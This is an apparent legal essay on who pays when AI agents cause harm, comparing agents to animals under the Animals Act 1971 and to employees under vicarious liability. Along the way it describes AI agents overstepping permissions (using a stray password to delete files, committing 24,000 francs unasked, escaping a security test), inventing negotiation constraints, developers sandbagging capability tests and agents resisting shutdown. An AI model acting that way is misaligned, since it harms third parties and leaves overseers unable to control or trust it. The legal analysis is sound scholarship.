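Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, has developed a "Canine Agentic Framework" with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Josh Joseph. It sorts AI agents by dangerousness and domestication. Dangerousness is how much harm an agent can do, which rises sharply if, for instance, it has access to money. Domestication, which Weinstock calls "domesticity" in the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, is the agent's relationship to a responsible party and how far anyone can control it. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives a second set of examples from the same team's work.

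| Class | Danger | Accountable owner? | Example in the Harvard Gazette | Example in Farrar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot | New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI | AI that prioritises emergency-room patients or controls a vehicle |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code | An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
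| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's crypto wallet | A future network of agents that earn money and create more agents, with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face as an early version |

The framework is partly meant for setting limits on agents before they cause harm. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, and that a shop could let agents browse but not buy. The long-term aim is to give ownerless agents, the framework's foxes and wolves, owners or some other way to answer for what they do, which would make them Pomeranians and pit bulls. This is sensible, because a rule about owners is no use to someone who can't find the agent's owner.

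The framework departs from animal law on who pays. Weinstock says that if a Pomeranian bites you, you sue its owner. At common law, that claim could easily fail if the owner had been careful and the dog had never shown any sign of biting. Moffatt's negligence claim against Air Canada succeeded, but under that known-propensity rule Moffatt would have had to show that the airline knew its chatbot was prone to wrong answers.

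The framework also uses "wolf" for an agent with no owner, but the law is harshest on people who keep wolves. In England, a keeper remains liable after an animal escapes, because under section 6(3) of the *Animals Act 1971* the last keeper of a lost animal remains its keeper until someone else takes it on. OpenAI's agents surprised the company by getting out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems, but they are known to have been OpenAI's. Legally, they look more like an escaped zoo lion than a wolf in a forest. Agents that have no owner are a separate and harder problem.

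### A proposal to adapt the Act

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) is mostly about crimes that an AI agent might organise by hiring people online, but it includes a short proposal to adapt the Animals Act into a law on AI agents. Krook treats the user as the agent's keeper and compares releasing an agent "into the wild" to letting a wild animal loose. An agent would be the equivalent of a dangerous species if, for example, it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards, or was an open model that nobody had tested by attacking it. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be liable for the resulting harm, even if the user had been careful and had not intended it.

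Krook questions this because an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, in which case the user would not know it was dangerous and would not be liable. If agents go wrong at random and only occasionally, users will often be in that position, though Krook thinks the danger may well be known in many other cases.

The doubt arises partly because Krook combines the two halves of section 2. A keeper's knowledge matters under section 2(2), which applies to horses and dogs, but not under section 2(1), where, as Lord Nicholls explained in the House of Lords, a keeper is liable even without realising that the animal is dangerous. If a statute put agents without safeguards in the same category as tigers, liability would not need to depend on what their users knew.

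There is real doubt about agents outside that category, but English courts have already reduced it. In *Welsh v Stokes and Another* (2007), a horse with no history of misbehaviour reared and fell on its rider. The court held that a keeper who knows how horses as a species behave in certain circumstances need not know more about the particular horse. By analogy, an office manager who had read that agents sometimes use stray passwords when they meet an obstacle would know enough, even if the manager's own agent had never done so.

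The Court of Appeal limited keepers' liability in *Ford v Seymour-Williams* (2021). A horse reared at a hunt meeting, fell on the groom riding it and died within minutes, probably of heart failure. Everyone involved knew that horses rear, for example out of disobedience. But experienced riders did not know that a horse might rear because of a catastrophic internal injury, so the keeper was not liable. Applied to AI agents, the case suggests that knowing agents sometimes behave strangely would not be enough to make a user liable. The user would have to know roughly what triggers the behaviour.

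Making the user the keeper seems the weaker part of Krook's proposal, because the office manager probably can't compensate the photographer for the lost archive or do much to make the agent safer. Krook separately proposes strict liability offences for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole, but these would not cover one photographer's lost files.

### What the comparison gets right

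The hacking statute gave the photographer no remedy because nobody had intended the agent to break in. Animal law was made to deal with unintended harm. No one supposed that the Henleys wanted their horses on the road or that the horses had planned to go there, and the House of Lords could decide who paid without discussing either question. Animals also act on their own without becoming defendants, so the comparison lets a court recognise an agent's autonomy and still make a person or company pay.

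Under the wild-animal rule, a court also doesn't have to work out why the agent acted. The photographer would have to prove whose agent it was and that it deleted the folders, but would not need the developer's training records. The English rule for ordinary animals lacks this advantage. In *Ford*, veterinary experts argued over whether Tommy had been disobedient or dying, and the answer decided the case. In a claim that Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 256* (2025) describes, the judge could find only that a racehorse had shied away from something it saw or heard on the gallops, or thought it had, and the rider lost. An agent's written reasoning is a better record than a horse leaves, but it is not reliable enough to make such an inquiry cheap.

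### The breeder goes home

A dog's keeper is the person who owns or possesses it. A breeder who sells a puppy normally stops being its keeper when the buyer takes it away, and after that is liable only on some other ground, such as carelessly selling a savage dog as a family pet. If the retailer is the keeper of its AI agent, the developer is in the breeder's position. The photographer could then recover from the retailer, a furniture shop, under the strict rule, while the company that trained the model to get round obstacles would face only ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product. The retailer might demand a safer agent or a lower price next time, but that would put only indirect pressure on a developer with thousands of customers.

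The best reply is that many developers, unlike someone who sells a puppy, keep control of what they supply. A business that uses a model through the developer's online service does not receive the model itself. The developer can monitor the model, alter it and switch it off, and has at least as good a claim to possess it as the business does. The Animals Act already allows an animal to have several keepers, for instance when one person owns a horse and another stables it. American courts have gone further and treated landlords, arena owners and event sponsors as keepers, according to the South Carolina Bar. Holding a developer liable for a model that it runs every day would not extend the idea much further.

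How well this reply works depends on how a company has deployed the agent. A law article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three cases: one firm builds and runs the agent, the developer and deployer are separate but known, or nobody can identify either. If one firm does both, it is the keeper on any view. If the developer and deployer are separate but known, a court or legislature could treat both as keepers and let them divide the liability between themselves, so the photographer would not have to choose the right defendant.

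The reply fails for open models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers are like breeders, since they cannot recall or even count the copies. A rule that treated only hosting developers as keepers would also encourage developers to escape liability by releasing their models to everyone. A legislature could avoid this by making developers liable whether or not they kept control, but that would be a new rule for manufacturers and would not need the animal analogy.

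### Whose first bite?

Suppose another shop's agent, built on the same model, used a password it came across last month and wiped a customer's files. It is unclear whether the one-bite rule would still protect the retailer from liability the first time its own agent causes harm.

A dog has a single history, but the retailer's agent may be one of thousands of copies running at once, and it may have existed only for the afternoon it spent moving files. If each copy counts as a new dog, hardly any copy will ever have a record, and the known-propensity rule will almost never make anyone liable. If the whole model counts as one dog, a single bad incident anywhere could put every keeper who had heard of it on notice. Developers also release new versions, some only slightly different from the old ones, and neither approach settles how much a version must change before it starts with a clean record.

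Courts have differed on whether liability requires knowledge that the particular animal is dangerous. In *Draper v Hodder*, a pack of dogs severely injured a small boy. The known-propensity claim failed because nobody could show which dogs had attacked him, and there was no evidence that any of them tended to bite people. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), the claimant asked the Washington Court of Appeals to impose strict liability for rams as an unusually dangerous class of livestock. The court refused and, as LexPlug's *Jay H. Rhodes v. Rodney MacHugh* reports, continued to require knowledge of the specific animal's dangerous tendencies. In *Welsh v Stokes*, the court accepted knowledge of the species instead.

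For AI agents, a record of past incidents should probably attach to the model rather than to the individual copy. Copies of a model share everything that training put into them, so one copy's behaviour is far better evidence about another copy than one spaniel's behaviour is about another spaniel. The main exception is behaviour that comes from the local set-up, such as careless permissions or a badly written instruction, where the incident is a warning about that set-up more than about the model. The law could carry the record over to new versions unless the developer shows that retraining removed the tendency.

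Krook argues that the same question almost defeats proposals to punish AI systems themselves. Punishing one copy is pointless because the user can open another, and punishing the model would also punish copies that did nothing wrong. Damages avoid most of this difficulty because the keeper pays them and no copy is punished.

### The advantage of not looking

A keeper who learns that an ordinary animal is dangerous becomes strictly liable for it, which gives keepers a reason not to find out. Suppose a developer tests its agent and discovers that it uses other people's passwords when it gets stuck. If that developer counts as a keeper, it now knows of a dangerous propensity and will have to pay for later incidents even if it takes every reasonable precaution. A rival that never ran the test can say that its agent had never seemed dangerous.

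The American phrase "reason to know" does not entirely solve this problem. In the Restatements, it covers what a sensible person would infer from facts they already have, and it creates no duty to look for more. Negligence law can impose such a duty, and a court might well find that a developer that tested nothing was careless. But the photographer would then have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

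Under this rule, victims can also weaken their claims by finding out too much. Counsel for the injured rider argued in the Court of Appeal that the more a claimant discovers about what triggered the animal, the harder it may become to prove that the keeper knew of that trigger. Lady Justice Carr answered that each case depends on its own facts and evidence. That is true, but a photographer who paid experts to trace the deletion to an obscure quirk of training could still lose because nobody could have known about the quirk.

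Legislators could solve the problem by dropping the knowledge requirement, as California did for dog bites, either for particular harms or for particular agents. The second option would mean treating the most dangerous agents like tigers from the start, as some draft laws on dangerous AI activities would do in different terms.

### Sorting agents by what they can do

The English definition of a dangerous species would be a poor guide to which AI agents should be treated as dangerous. It excludes any species that people commonly domesticate, and AI agents are already common in offices. Mulheron discusses McQuaker v Goddard, in which a court classed a camel as a domestic animal, so its keeper was not strictly liable for a bite. By the same logic, an agent able to break into a hospital's computers would count as domestic because many businesses used one.

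The other half of the definition is more useful. It covers species, such as the elephants kept in circuses, that may seldom do damage but are likely to do severe damage when they do. The law could use measured capability in the same way for AI agents. A test can show whether an agent is able to break into a protected system, and a legislature could attach strict liability to that ability without predicting how often the agent will use it.

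Weinstock's point about money complicates the test, because the same model is more dangerous with a bank login than without one. An agent's class would therefore have to depend on both the model and its permissions. The developer largely controls the model and the deployer largely controls the permissions, which is another reason to treat both as keepers. Developers would also have a reason to make their agents do badly on the test, so someone else should probably run it.

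The Washington court gave two reasons for not reclassifying rams, and AI developers would no doubt offer both. The first was that negligence already requires care "commensurate with the character of the animal". This is a serious argument if courts can work out what such care involves, which they have not yet done for AI agents. The second was that male animals are useful for breeding. This is less persuasive, because people could still keep rams under strict liability. Those who profit from the rams would have to pay for the damage, and most could afford to if rams are as useful as the court believed.

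### Contracts, instructions and updates

Animals do not make contracts, so animal law would not help a court decide whether the retailer had to pay for something its AI agent bought.

Animals also don't take instructions the way an AI agent does. A person who sets a dog on a neighbour commits an ordinary intentional tort, while a person whose dog escapes has usually given it no relevant instruction. Much of the work people give to agents falls between these two cases. *Acting with AI* (2026) observes that the user may not have fully chosen the path that led to the harm, while the developer did not specifically foresee it. It distinguishes "autonomous drift" from using the system purely as a tool and from planning a task together with it. Animal law fits drift fairly well but offers little guidance on joint planning. It also has no equivalent of the developer's standing instructions to the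 agent, which apply alongside the user's requests. Animals aren't expected to understand and follow laws, whereas *Law-Following AI*, an article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues for designing agents that obey human laws.

Updates cause a more practical difficulty. People learn what a dog is like by living with it, but the retailer might use an agent without trouble for a year and then have the developer replace the model overnight. The closest case is *Turnbull v Warrener*, which involved a horse called Gem. Gem had never disobeyed a rider until his owner fitted a bridle without a bit after he had some dental work. Gem would not slow down, swerved through a gap in a hedge and threw his rider. The Court of Appeal treated failing to respond to instructions given through unfamiliar equipment as characteristic of horses in that situation. By the same reasoning, a recent update could be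 one of the "particular circumstances" in which agents tend to misbehave, and a keeper who knew that could be liable despite the agent's good record. But Gem's owner had fitted the new bridle herself, and she and the rider could try it out in an enclosed arena first. The retailer may not know that its agent has changed, so liability for the update should fall at least partly on the developer that sent it.

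## What follows if an AI agent is treated like an employee?

Employees, unlike animals, take instructions and make contracts, so employment law addresses many issues that animal law does not. Its main rule on harm to outsiders is vicarious liability, which makes even a careful employer pay for torts its employees commit in the course of the job.

Suppose the furniture retailer had asked a human clerk to move its old records, and the clerk had found the contractor's note, logged in with the administrator's password and deleted the photographer's folders to make room. The photographer would probably recover damages from the retailer, if the court accepted that the tort covers lost data. People who compare AI agents to employees mostly want the same result when software does the clerk's work.

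### What the victim has to show

The photographer would need to prove that the clerk was an employee, that the clerk committed a tort, and that the tort was connected closely enough with the job to fall within the scope of employment.

Courts decide whether someone is an employee mainly by looking at control. A company that directs how a person works is usually an employer. If it instead orders a result and leaves the method to the other party, it has usually hired an independent contractor and is generally not liable for that contractor's torts. In *Kerl v. Rasmussen*, a 2004 case that Lior quotes, the Wisconsin Supreme Court called vicarious liability an exception to a fault-based system and confined it to principals who control, or have the right to control, the other party's physical conduct.

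This rule is milder than the one for wolves because an employer is liable only if the employee commits a tort. If the storage service had wrongly labelled the photographer's folders as the retailer's, a careful clerk might have deleted them too, so the retailer would owe nothing.

An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites a rule in the Restatement of Agency that makes principals liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". The harm must have been foreseeable, and Kolt doubts that this condition suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so hard to predict. Victims can already bring negligence claims over AI agents, so the employee comparison adds something substantial only if it includes vicarious liability.

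### Frolics, detours and a drunken sailor

The oldest test of scope of employment comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a servant's horse and cart knocked down a pedestrian in London. Baron Parke told the jury that a master is liable if the servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own". Under this test, an employer is liable if a delivery driver hits someone while going two streets out of the way for a sandwich, but not if the driver has taken the van to the seaside for the weekend.

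Forbidding an act does not by itself put it outside the scope of an employee's job, so the employer can still be liable for it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had instructed its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct rival omnibuses. One driver pulled across the road to block a rival omnibus and damaged it. The company had to pay because the driver was doing its work, although in a way it had prohibited.

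The American case that extends the idea furthest is *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A Coast Guard ship was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn when a sailor named Lane came back drunk from shore leave. On his way to the ship, he turned some wheels on the dock wall, which opened valves and let in water. The ship slid off its blocks and part of the dock sank. Turning the wheels was not part of Lane's work for the Coast Guard, so the government argued that it was not liable.

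Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable anyway. Some damage to the dock is a characteristic risk of keeping a ship and its crew there, because the crew has to cross the dock to reach the ship and sailors sometimes come back drunk. Friendly added that the government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because a sailor in a bar poses no greater risk than any other customer.

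The UK Supreme Court took a narrower view in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. When he had to send payroll data to the company's outside auditors, he kept a copy, and later he posted the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. Thousands of them sued Morrisons. Two lower courts held the company liable, but the Supreme Court reversed them. It held that Morrisons was not liable merely because the job had given Skelton the opportunity to leak the data. His motive also mattered, since he was pursuing a vendetta against his employer rather than furthering its business.

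### An agent that breaks rules to finish its task

The retailer's agent used somebody else's password because it had files to move, so it is much more like the omnibus driver than like Skelton. Under the Restatement rule that Lior quotes, an act is outside the scope of employment only if it is part of "an independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An English court would find no vendetta like Skelton's. If the retailer had told the agent never to use passwords it had not been given, that instruction would protect the retailer no more than the omnibus company's instruction protected the company.

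Gervais and Nay provide some evidence that agents under pressure tend to change their methods rather than their goals. They asked an agent to build a small web server with a login system and, in fifty trials, obstructed it with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and in some runs it switched to another programming language. The trials with the most obstacles had the highest completion rate.

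The experiment was small and covered one kind of task, and none of the obstacles was legal or moral. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, also ran the trials and did the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance. Still, the finding matches what happened to the photographer, and using a new method for the same task is at most a detour from the assigned work.

Lior goes further and argues that an AI agent can never leave the scope of its employment, because it has a single purpose and what Lior calls "excessive loyalty". That was more plausible in 2020, when most systems did one thing. A general-purpose agent can do something that nobody who deployed it wanted, such as following instructions that a stranger has planted on a web page. A court could compare that agent to a clerk fooled by a con artist, and such a clerk is usually still acting within the scope of employment.

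If an agent drops its task and starts a project of its own, the Restatement's wording would probably put that conduct outside the scope of employment. The retailer would then escape liability because its agent had misbehaved more seriously than usual. Friendly's approach avoids this result because a court could ask whether such conduct is a characteristic risk of giving agents access to other people's data. The court could answer from evidence about agents in general, without looking for a motive. If courts borrow a scope test for AI agents, they should probably use this one.

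*Acting with AI*, a paper of June 2026, instead applies the old distinction to what it calls autonomous drift. It suggests that courts look at the agent's log and ask four things about the harmful step:

- whether a human had set an overall goal
- whether a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connects that goal to the step
- whether the step was within the agent's declared scope and permissions
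- whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, for example by being irreversible or affecting outsiders, without anyone's confirmation.

If the chain exists, the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end. If there is no chain, or the agent was pursuing a new final aim, it replaced the authorised end with its own and was on a frolic. The user is then no longer vicariously liable, and the developer is strictly liable for defective design because it built an agent that could abandon the plan without checking with anyone.

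Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The paper uses this as its example of an unauthorised means, since the payment was a way of getting to Davos but nobody had authorised it.

*Acting with AI* compares this user to someone who hires an independent contractor, setting the goal and leaving the method open, rather than to a master, who is liable for a servant's detour. The user therefore tends to escape liability here too, and it shifts towards whoever gave the agent so much freedom. Using the stray password would also be an unauthorised means, so a retailer in the user's position could make the same argument to the photographer.

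Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning, which applies to this proposal, that if liability depends on control, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". A retailer would look like an employer if it approved every deletion, but like a contractor's customer if it never checked. *Acting with AI* reduces the problem by making users share the fault if they knowingly give an agent blanket authority, and by holding developers and deployers at fault for missing approval steps. The Wisconsin court's wording offers a simpler answer because it treats the right to control as enough. A business that can narrow its agent's permissions or switch it off has that right, even if it never does either.

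### The missing wrong

The most serious legal obstacle is that vicarious liability is derivative, meaning that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort. An AI agent cannot commit one because it owes the photographer no duty. The chapter *AI as Agents* (2022) notes that applying agency law seems to require making the software a legal person first. Simon Chesterman, quoted by Kolt, calls the agency comparison "actively unhelpful" for this reason.

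An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even when the victim cannot sue the employee. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), a woman was injured by a car that her husband was driving for his employer. New York law did not let a wife sue her husband for negligence, but Cardozo held that she could still sue the company because her husband's driving was wrongful even though he was immune. An AI agent cannot be sued either, but its conduct also involves no underlying legal wrong, so a court or legislature has to supply one.

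The most direct way to treat an AI agent like an employee is to judge its conduct as if a human had done it. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes this for software that a corporation substantially controls and substantially benefits from. The corporation would be liable for harm caused by such an "employed algorithm" just as if a human employee had caused it. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, reaches a similar result by putting autonomous machines in a new legal category, agents without personhood, and making their deployers liable for their torts.

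This works well for the photographer. Most people know roughly how a careful clerk treats a stranger's password and files. The photographer would have to prove what the agent did and that a careful clerk would not have done it, but would not have to show a fault in the retailer's management or the developer's training.

The comparison is less useful for work that no human does in the same way. An agent may check ten thousand files in a minute and miss something that a person would have noticed, or that only a machine could have caught. Courts could hold the agent to the standard of other agents with similar skills, as agency law does with human specialists. Kolt warns that if agents built for medicine or finance had to meet a higher standard than general-purpose ones, the richest developers might stop building them and leave the work to companies with less money to spend on safety.

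Lior avoids the obstacle differently, by accepting that the principal's liability is not really vicarious. The principal is primarily liable, and the victim need not identify anyone else who did wrong. An employer can in theory recover the damages from a careless employee, but nobody can recover anything from an AI agent. An insurance policy that covers vicarious liability also may not cover primary liability. The larger problem is that Lior's rule leaves open what the agent must have done wrong. If any harm is enough, the retailer is strictly liable, like someone who keeps a wolf, and the comparison with employees adds little to the rule beyond a familiar name.

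### Objective standards and functional intent

Ayres and Balkin propose two ways for courts to handle agents that lack intentions. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, even where a human defendant would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law usually considers people's states of mind to protect human freedom. An American politician who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of public debate. AI programs have no such freedom and are not frightened. Ayres and Balkin conclude that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This seems right, and it strongly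 supports the employee comparison in general. If a retailer pays for a clerk's mistakes but not for an AI agent's, it has a reason to replace the clerk even when the agent is more dangerous.

They are less clear about whose conduct courts should judge. In some passages, the principal is liable for what the agent did, as an employer would be. In others, holding the agent to an objective standard just means requiring reasonable care from the people who design and use it. When they discuss a chatbot that invents crimes, they compare it to a badly designed product, whose makers are liable if they were negligent, and reject the comparison with a careless journalist. The photographer would much prefer the first approach, because a carefully run retailer whose agent behaved badly would have to pay under it but would owe nothing under the second.

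Gervais and Nay are more willing to say that an agent acted intentionally, because they think the law has never treated intent as a description of someone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller insisted he had been joking, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. American courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' intentions to the corporation.

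One proposal uses five factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how much initiative it takes, how persistently it pursues a goal through obstacles, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The answer can differ between areas of law, so the same act could count as intentional in a damages claim but not in a prosecution.

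Initiative and persistence are sensible evidence of purpose, and the retailer's agent showed both when it went looking for a password. Adding opacity is odd, because a system does not act more deliberately when nobody can explain it. Gervais and Nay also suggest that courts draw inferences against defendants who control a system and cannot explain its behaviour. That is a good idea on its own, since it gives defendants a reason to keep proper records and does not need a theory of intent.

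Most claims over AI agents would not require a finding of intent. Negligence is already an objective standard, so a court could decide the photographer's case by comparing the agent with a careful clerk, without settling whether the agent intended anything. Functional intent would matter more for torts such as fraud. In a second experiment, Gervais and Nay had pairs of agents negotiate software licences a hundred times, and the agents regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A human negotiator who did that might expose an employer to a claim for misrepresentation. An AI agent's deployer might not be liable for the same false statement unless the law had some substitute for the human negotiator's knowledge that it was false.

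None of these solutions is established law. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis reviewed the available models and found that most failed his criteria, which included good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption.

### Pay, monitoring and dismissal

Employers can influence how human workers behave by paying for good work, watching for bad work and dismissing people who keep causing trouble. Kolt argues that all three methods may fail with AI agents.

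Bonuses and fines work on people because people want money. An AI agent does not want money unless someone trains it to, and an agent that cared about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with the business it worked for. Kolt adds that incentives may address the wrong problem. Human agents often cause harm by being disloyal, but AI agents often cause it because they cannot do the task, which a bonus would not change.

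Monitoring is difficult because agents work quickly and in large numbers, and because it can be hard to tell whether a decision was good. A business that had a person check every step would lose most of the benefit of using an agent. It could use other AI agents as monitors, but these might fail in the same ways.

Dismissing an AI agent may be expensive if the business depends on it, and some agents might resist being switched off. The prospect of losing a job, a licence or a reputation also does not deter a system that values none of them. Training agents to value their own freedom would make things worse by giving them a reason to resist shutdown.

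These are good reasons not to manage an AI agent like a person, but they are much weaker objections to vicarious liability, because the employer pays the damages. The retailer does want money, so the threat of damages can deter it. Diamantis (2020) argues that a corporation will design, monitor and modify an algorithm it controls more carefully if it could be held liable. Kolt doesn't really disagree, and favours basing liability on who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it.

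The company behind an agent can also control and test it in ways no employer can with a clerk. It can limit which files the agent can open, record every action, and test the agent on the same job a thousand times with passwords left where it can find them. If the agent uses one, whoever controls the model can retrain it. Kolt accepts that AI agents can produce detailed records automatically and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. Human employees may take some extra care because they fear being sued, but claims against them are rare, so little deterrence is lost when the worker is software.

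Vicarious liability also makes even a careful employer pay each time an agent does something that would be a tort if a clerk did it, so it gives that employer reasons to act that negligence does not. Lior's main economic argument is that this makes principals consider how much they use their agents as well as how carefully. The retailer might let an agent copy files but have a person delete them, even if no court would have called it careless to let the agent do both.

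The scope test could create a similar incentive. Gervais and Nay suggest that an agent's standing instructions may define the scope of its employment, so a broad mandate would expose the principal to more liability and give the retailer a reason to assign narrow tasks. Courts would have to check that the limits actually constrained the agent. An instruction to respect other people's property is easy to write but may not stop the agent from deleting other customers' files. A login without permission to delete those files will. Under *Limpus*, a prohibition that staff ignore does not protect their employer from liability.

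Lior also considers the objection that damages will deter nobody because everyone will insure. Insurers can charge more to businesses with a bad record and make them pay the first part of each loss, and Lior expects them to do this for AI agents too. This depends on whether insurers can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one, which may be difficult while the models keep changing.

Friendly's own judgment in *Bushey* raises a better objection. He doubted that making the government pay would prevent many accidents. If dock owners bore such losses themselves, they might put locks on their valves, which would probably prevent more accidents than anything a shipowner could do about drunken sailors. He held the government liable because he thought it fair that an enterprise should answer for the risks characteristic of its activities.

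Like the unlocked valve, a flaw in the storage service contributed to the photographer's loss, since one customer's login could delete another customer's files. If the service was also careless, the retailer could ask it to share the damages, so vicarious liability need not remove the service's reason to fix the flaw. A larger problem is that the retailer can restrict its agent but cannot retrain it. Vicarious liability gives the developer a reason to improve the model only if the law also treats the developer as an employer, or if deployers can pass the cost back to the developer.

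## If an agent is like an employee, who is the employer?

A human clerk normally has one employer, so a victim of the clerk's mistake knows whom to sue. A retailer's AI agent has several possible employers. Suppose the retailer rents the agent from its developer. The developer trained the model and wrote instructions that apply to every customer, and a hosting company runs the model. The retailer decided which files and logins the agent could access, and its office manager typed the request.

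The photographer has a claim against the furniture retailer if the retailer is the employer, or against the developer if the developer is. The developer can probably pay and can also retrain the model. The office manager is not a serious candidate because he or she was working for the retailer, but a private user has no company to be liable in their place. In the Singapore paper's example, Alice's assistant hacked a cloud provider. If Alice were its employer, she would be liable for an agent she could not have corrected and for damage she could not afford to pay for.

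Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply agency law to AI agents in some detail, but they assume that the principal has enough control to be vicariously liable. When the agent is rented, that control is in dispute. Courts have decided similar disputes about human workers for about two centuries.

### The crane driver

In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a Liverpool harbour authority hired out a mobile crane and its driver to a firm that loaded and unloaded ships. The driver carelessly injured a man on the quay. The firm had told the driver what to lift and where to put it, but could not tell him how to work the crane, and he testified that he took orders from nobody. The House of Lords held that the authority was still his employer and had to pay damages.

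Under the borrowed-servant rule, the regular employer remains liable for a worker on loan unless control over how the work is done has passed to the borrower. In England, the regular employer must prove that control has passed. Cardozo took a similar view in *Charles v. Barrett* (1922), where an express company had hired a van and driver by the hour from a trucking firm. The trucking firm remained the employer because it had shared its command of the driver without giving it up.

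A developer that rents out agents looks a lot like the harbour authority. The customer chooses the task, but the developer's training largely determines how the agent deals with obstacles, so on this reasoning the developer is liable.

The harbour authority's conditions of hire stated that the driver would be the hirer's servant. The Lords held that this clause did not settle who had to pay the injured man, who had never agreed to it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on AI and agency law, notes that AI providers, too, often use terms of service to cap their liability and restrict customers' remedies. Such terms may decide how the developer and the retailer share the cost, but they should not affect the photographer's claim.

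The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the loading firm could not have told the driver which lever to pull, while the retailer can tell its agent how to do a job, restrict its access and insist on approving each deletion. A court might therefore find that the retailer had taken control of the step that went wrong. American courts also weigh other factors, such as who owns the equipment and how long the loan lasts. The developer owns all the equipment, which suggests that it is the employer, but the retailer may use the agent every day for years, which suggests that the retailer is.

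### Two employers at once

English lawyers long assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a worker's mistake. The Court of Appeal abandoned that assumption in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005). One firm had supplied a fitter's mate to another for work in a factory, where he crawled through some ducting and broke part of the sprinkler system, flooding the building. Each firm had someone there who could and should have stopped him, so the court made both liable and divided the damages equally.

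Treating both companies as employers seems the best fit for a rented AI agent, since the developer and the retailer could each have prevented the deletion. The photographer can then recover everything from whichever can pay, and the two companies can argue afterwards about how to split the cost.

American "joint employment" is less useful, though it sounds like the same idea. It comes mostly from wage and labour statutes, under which a company that shares control of another firm's workers may owe them wages or have to bargain with their union. Courts look at who can hire and fire, who sets pay and schedules, and who keeps the employment records. An AI agent isn't paid, and these tests are meant to protect workers, not strangers whom the workers injure.

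Franchising is a closer comparison. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), an employee of a franchised restaurant alleged sexual harassment by a supervisor and sued Domino's as well as the restaurant's owner. The California Supreme Court ruled for Domino's, which set detailed standards for its restaurants but left hiring, supervision and discipline to their owners. A developer could likewise argue that it sets general standards and leaves customers to manage their own agents. However, a developer can change an agent's behaviour overnight with an update, and Domino's had no comparable control over the supervisor.

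### A van, or a van with a driver?

Clients are generally not liable for an independent contractor's torts, with exceptions for some especially dangerous work and for non-delegable duties. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable for sexual assaults allegedly committed by a doctor it had paid to examine job applicants. The doctor ran his own business and had other clients.

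An AI agent has no business of its own, so a retailer cannot use this rule by calling its agent a contractor. The only possible contractor is the developer. When a mover drops a piano on a neighbour's car, the removal firm is liable because it employs the mover, and the customer who hired the firm is not. If the developer is like the removal firm, the developer is the agent's employer and the retailer escapes vicarious liability.

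The developer's best answer is that it supplies a tool and employs no one, like a company that rents out vans without drivers. But as Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, the user of ordinary software specifies each operation, while the user of an AI agent specifies a goal and the system chooses the means. That makes an agent more like a van with a driver, who chooses the route. A developer that advertises its agent's ability to work unsupervised will find it awkward to tell a court that it supplied only a tool.

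Like the rules on animals, these rules place little liability on developers who release open models. Such a developer is more like the college that trained the clerk, and colleges are not liable for their graduates' torts. A hosting company that supplies only computing power is like the clerk's landlord, who is not liable either.

The chain may also be longer, since an agent can pass part of a task to another company's agent. Gabison and Xian suggest that a principal who carelessly chooses the original agent may be liable for negligent selection, while that agent's choice of helpers is more likely to lead to a claim of negligent supervision. Both claims require proof of carelessness, so a victim at the end of a long chain could be left with an ordinary negligence case.

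### *Mobley v. Workday*

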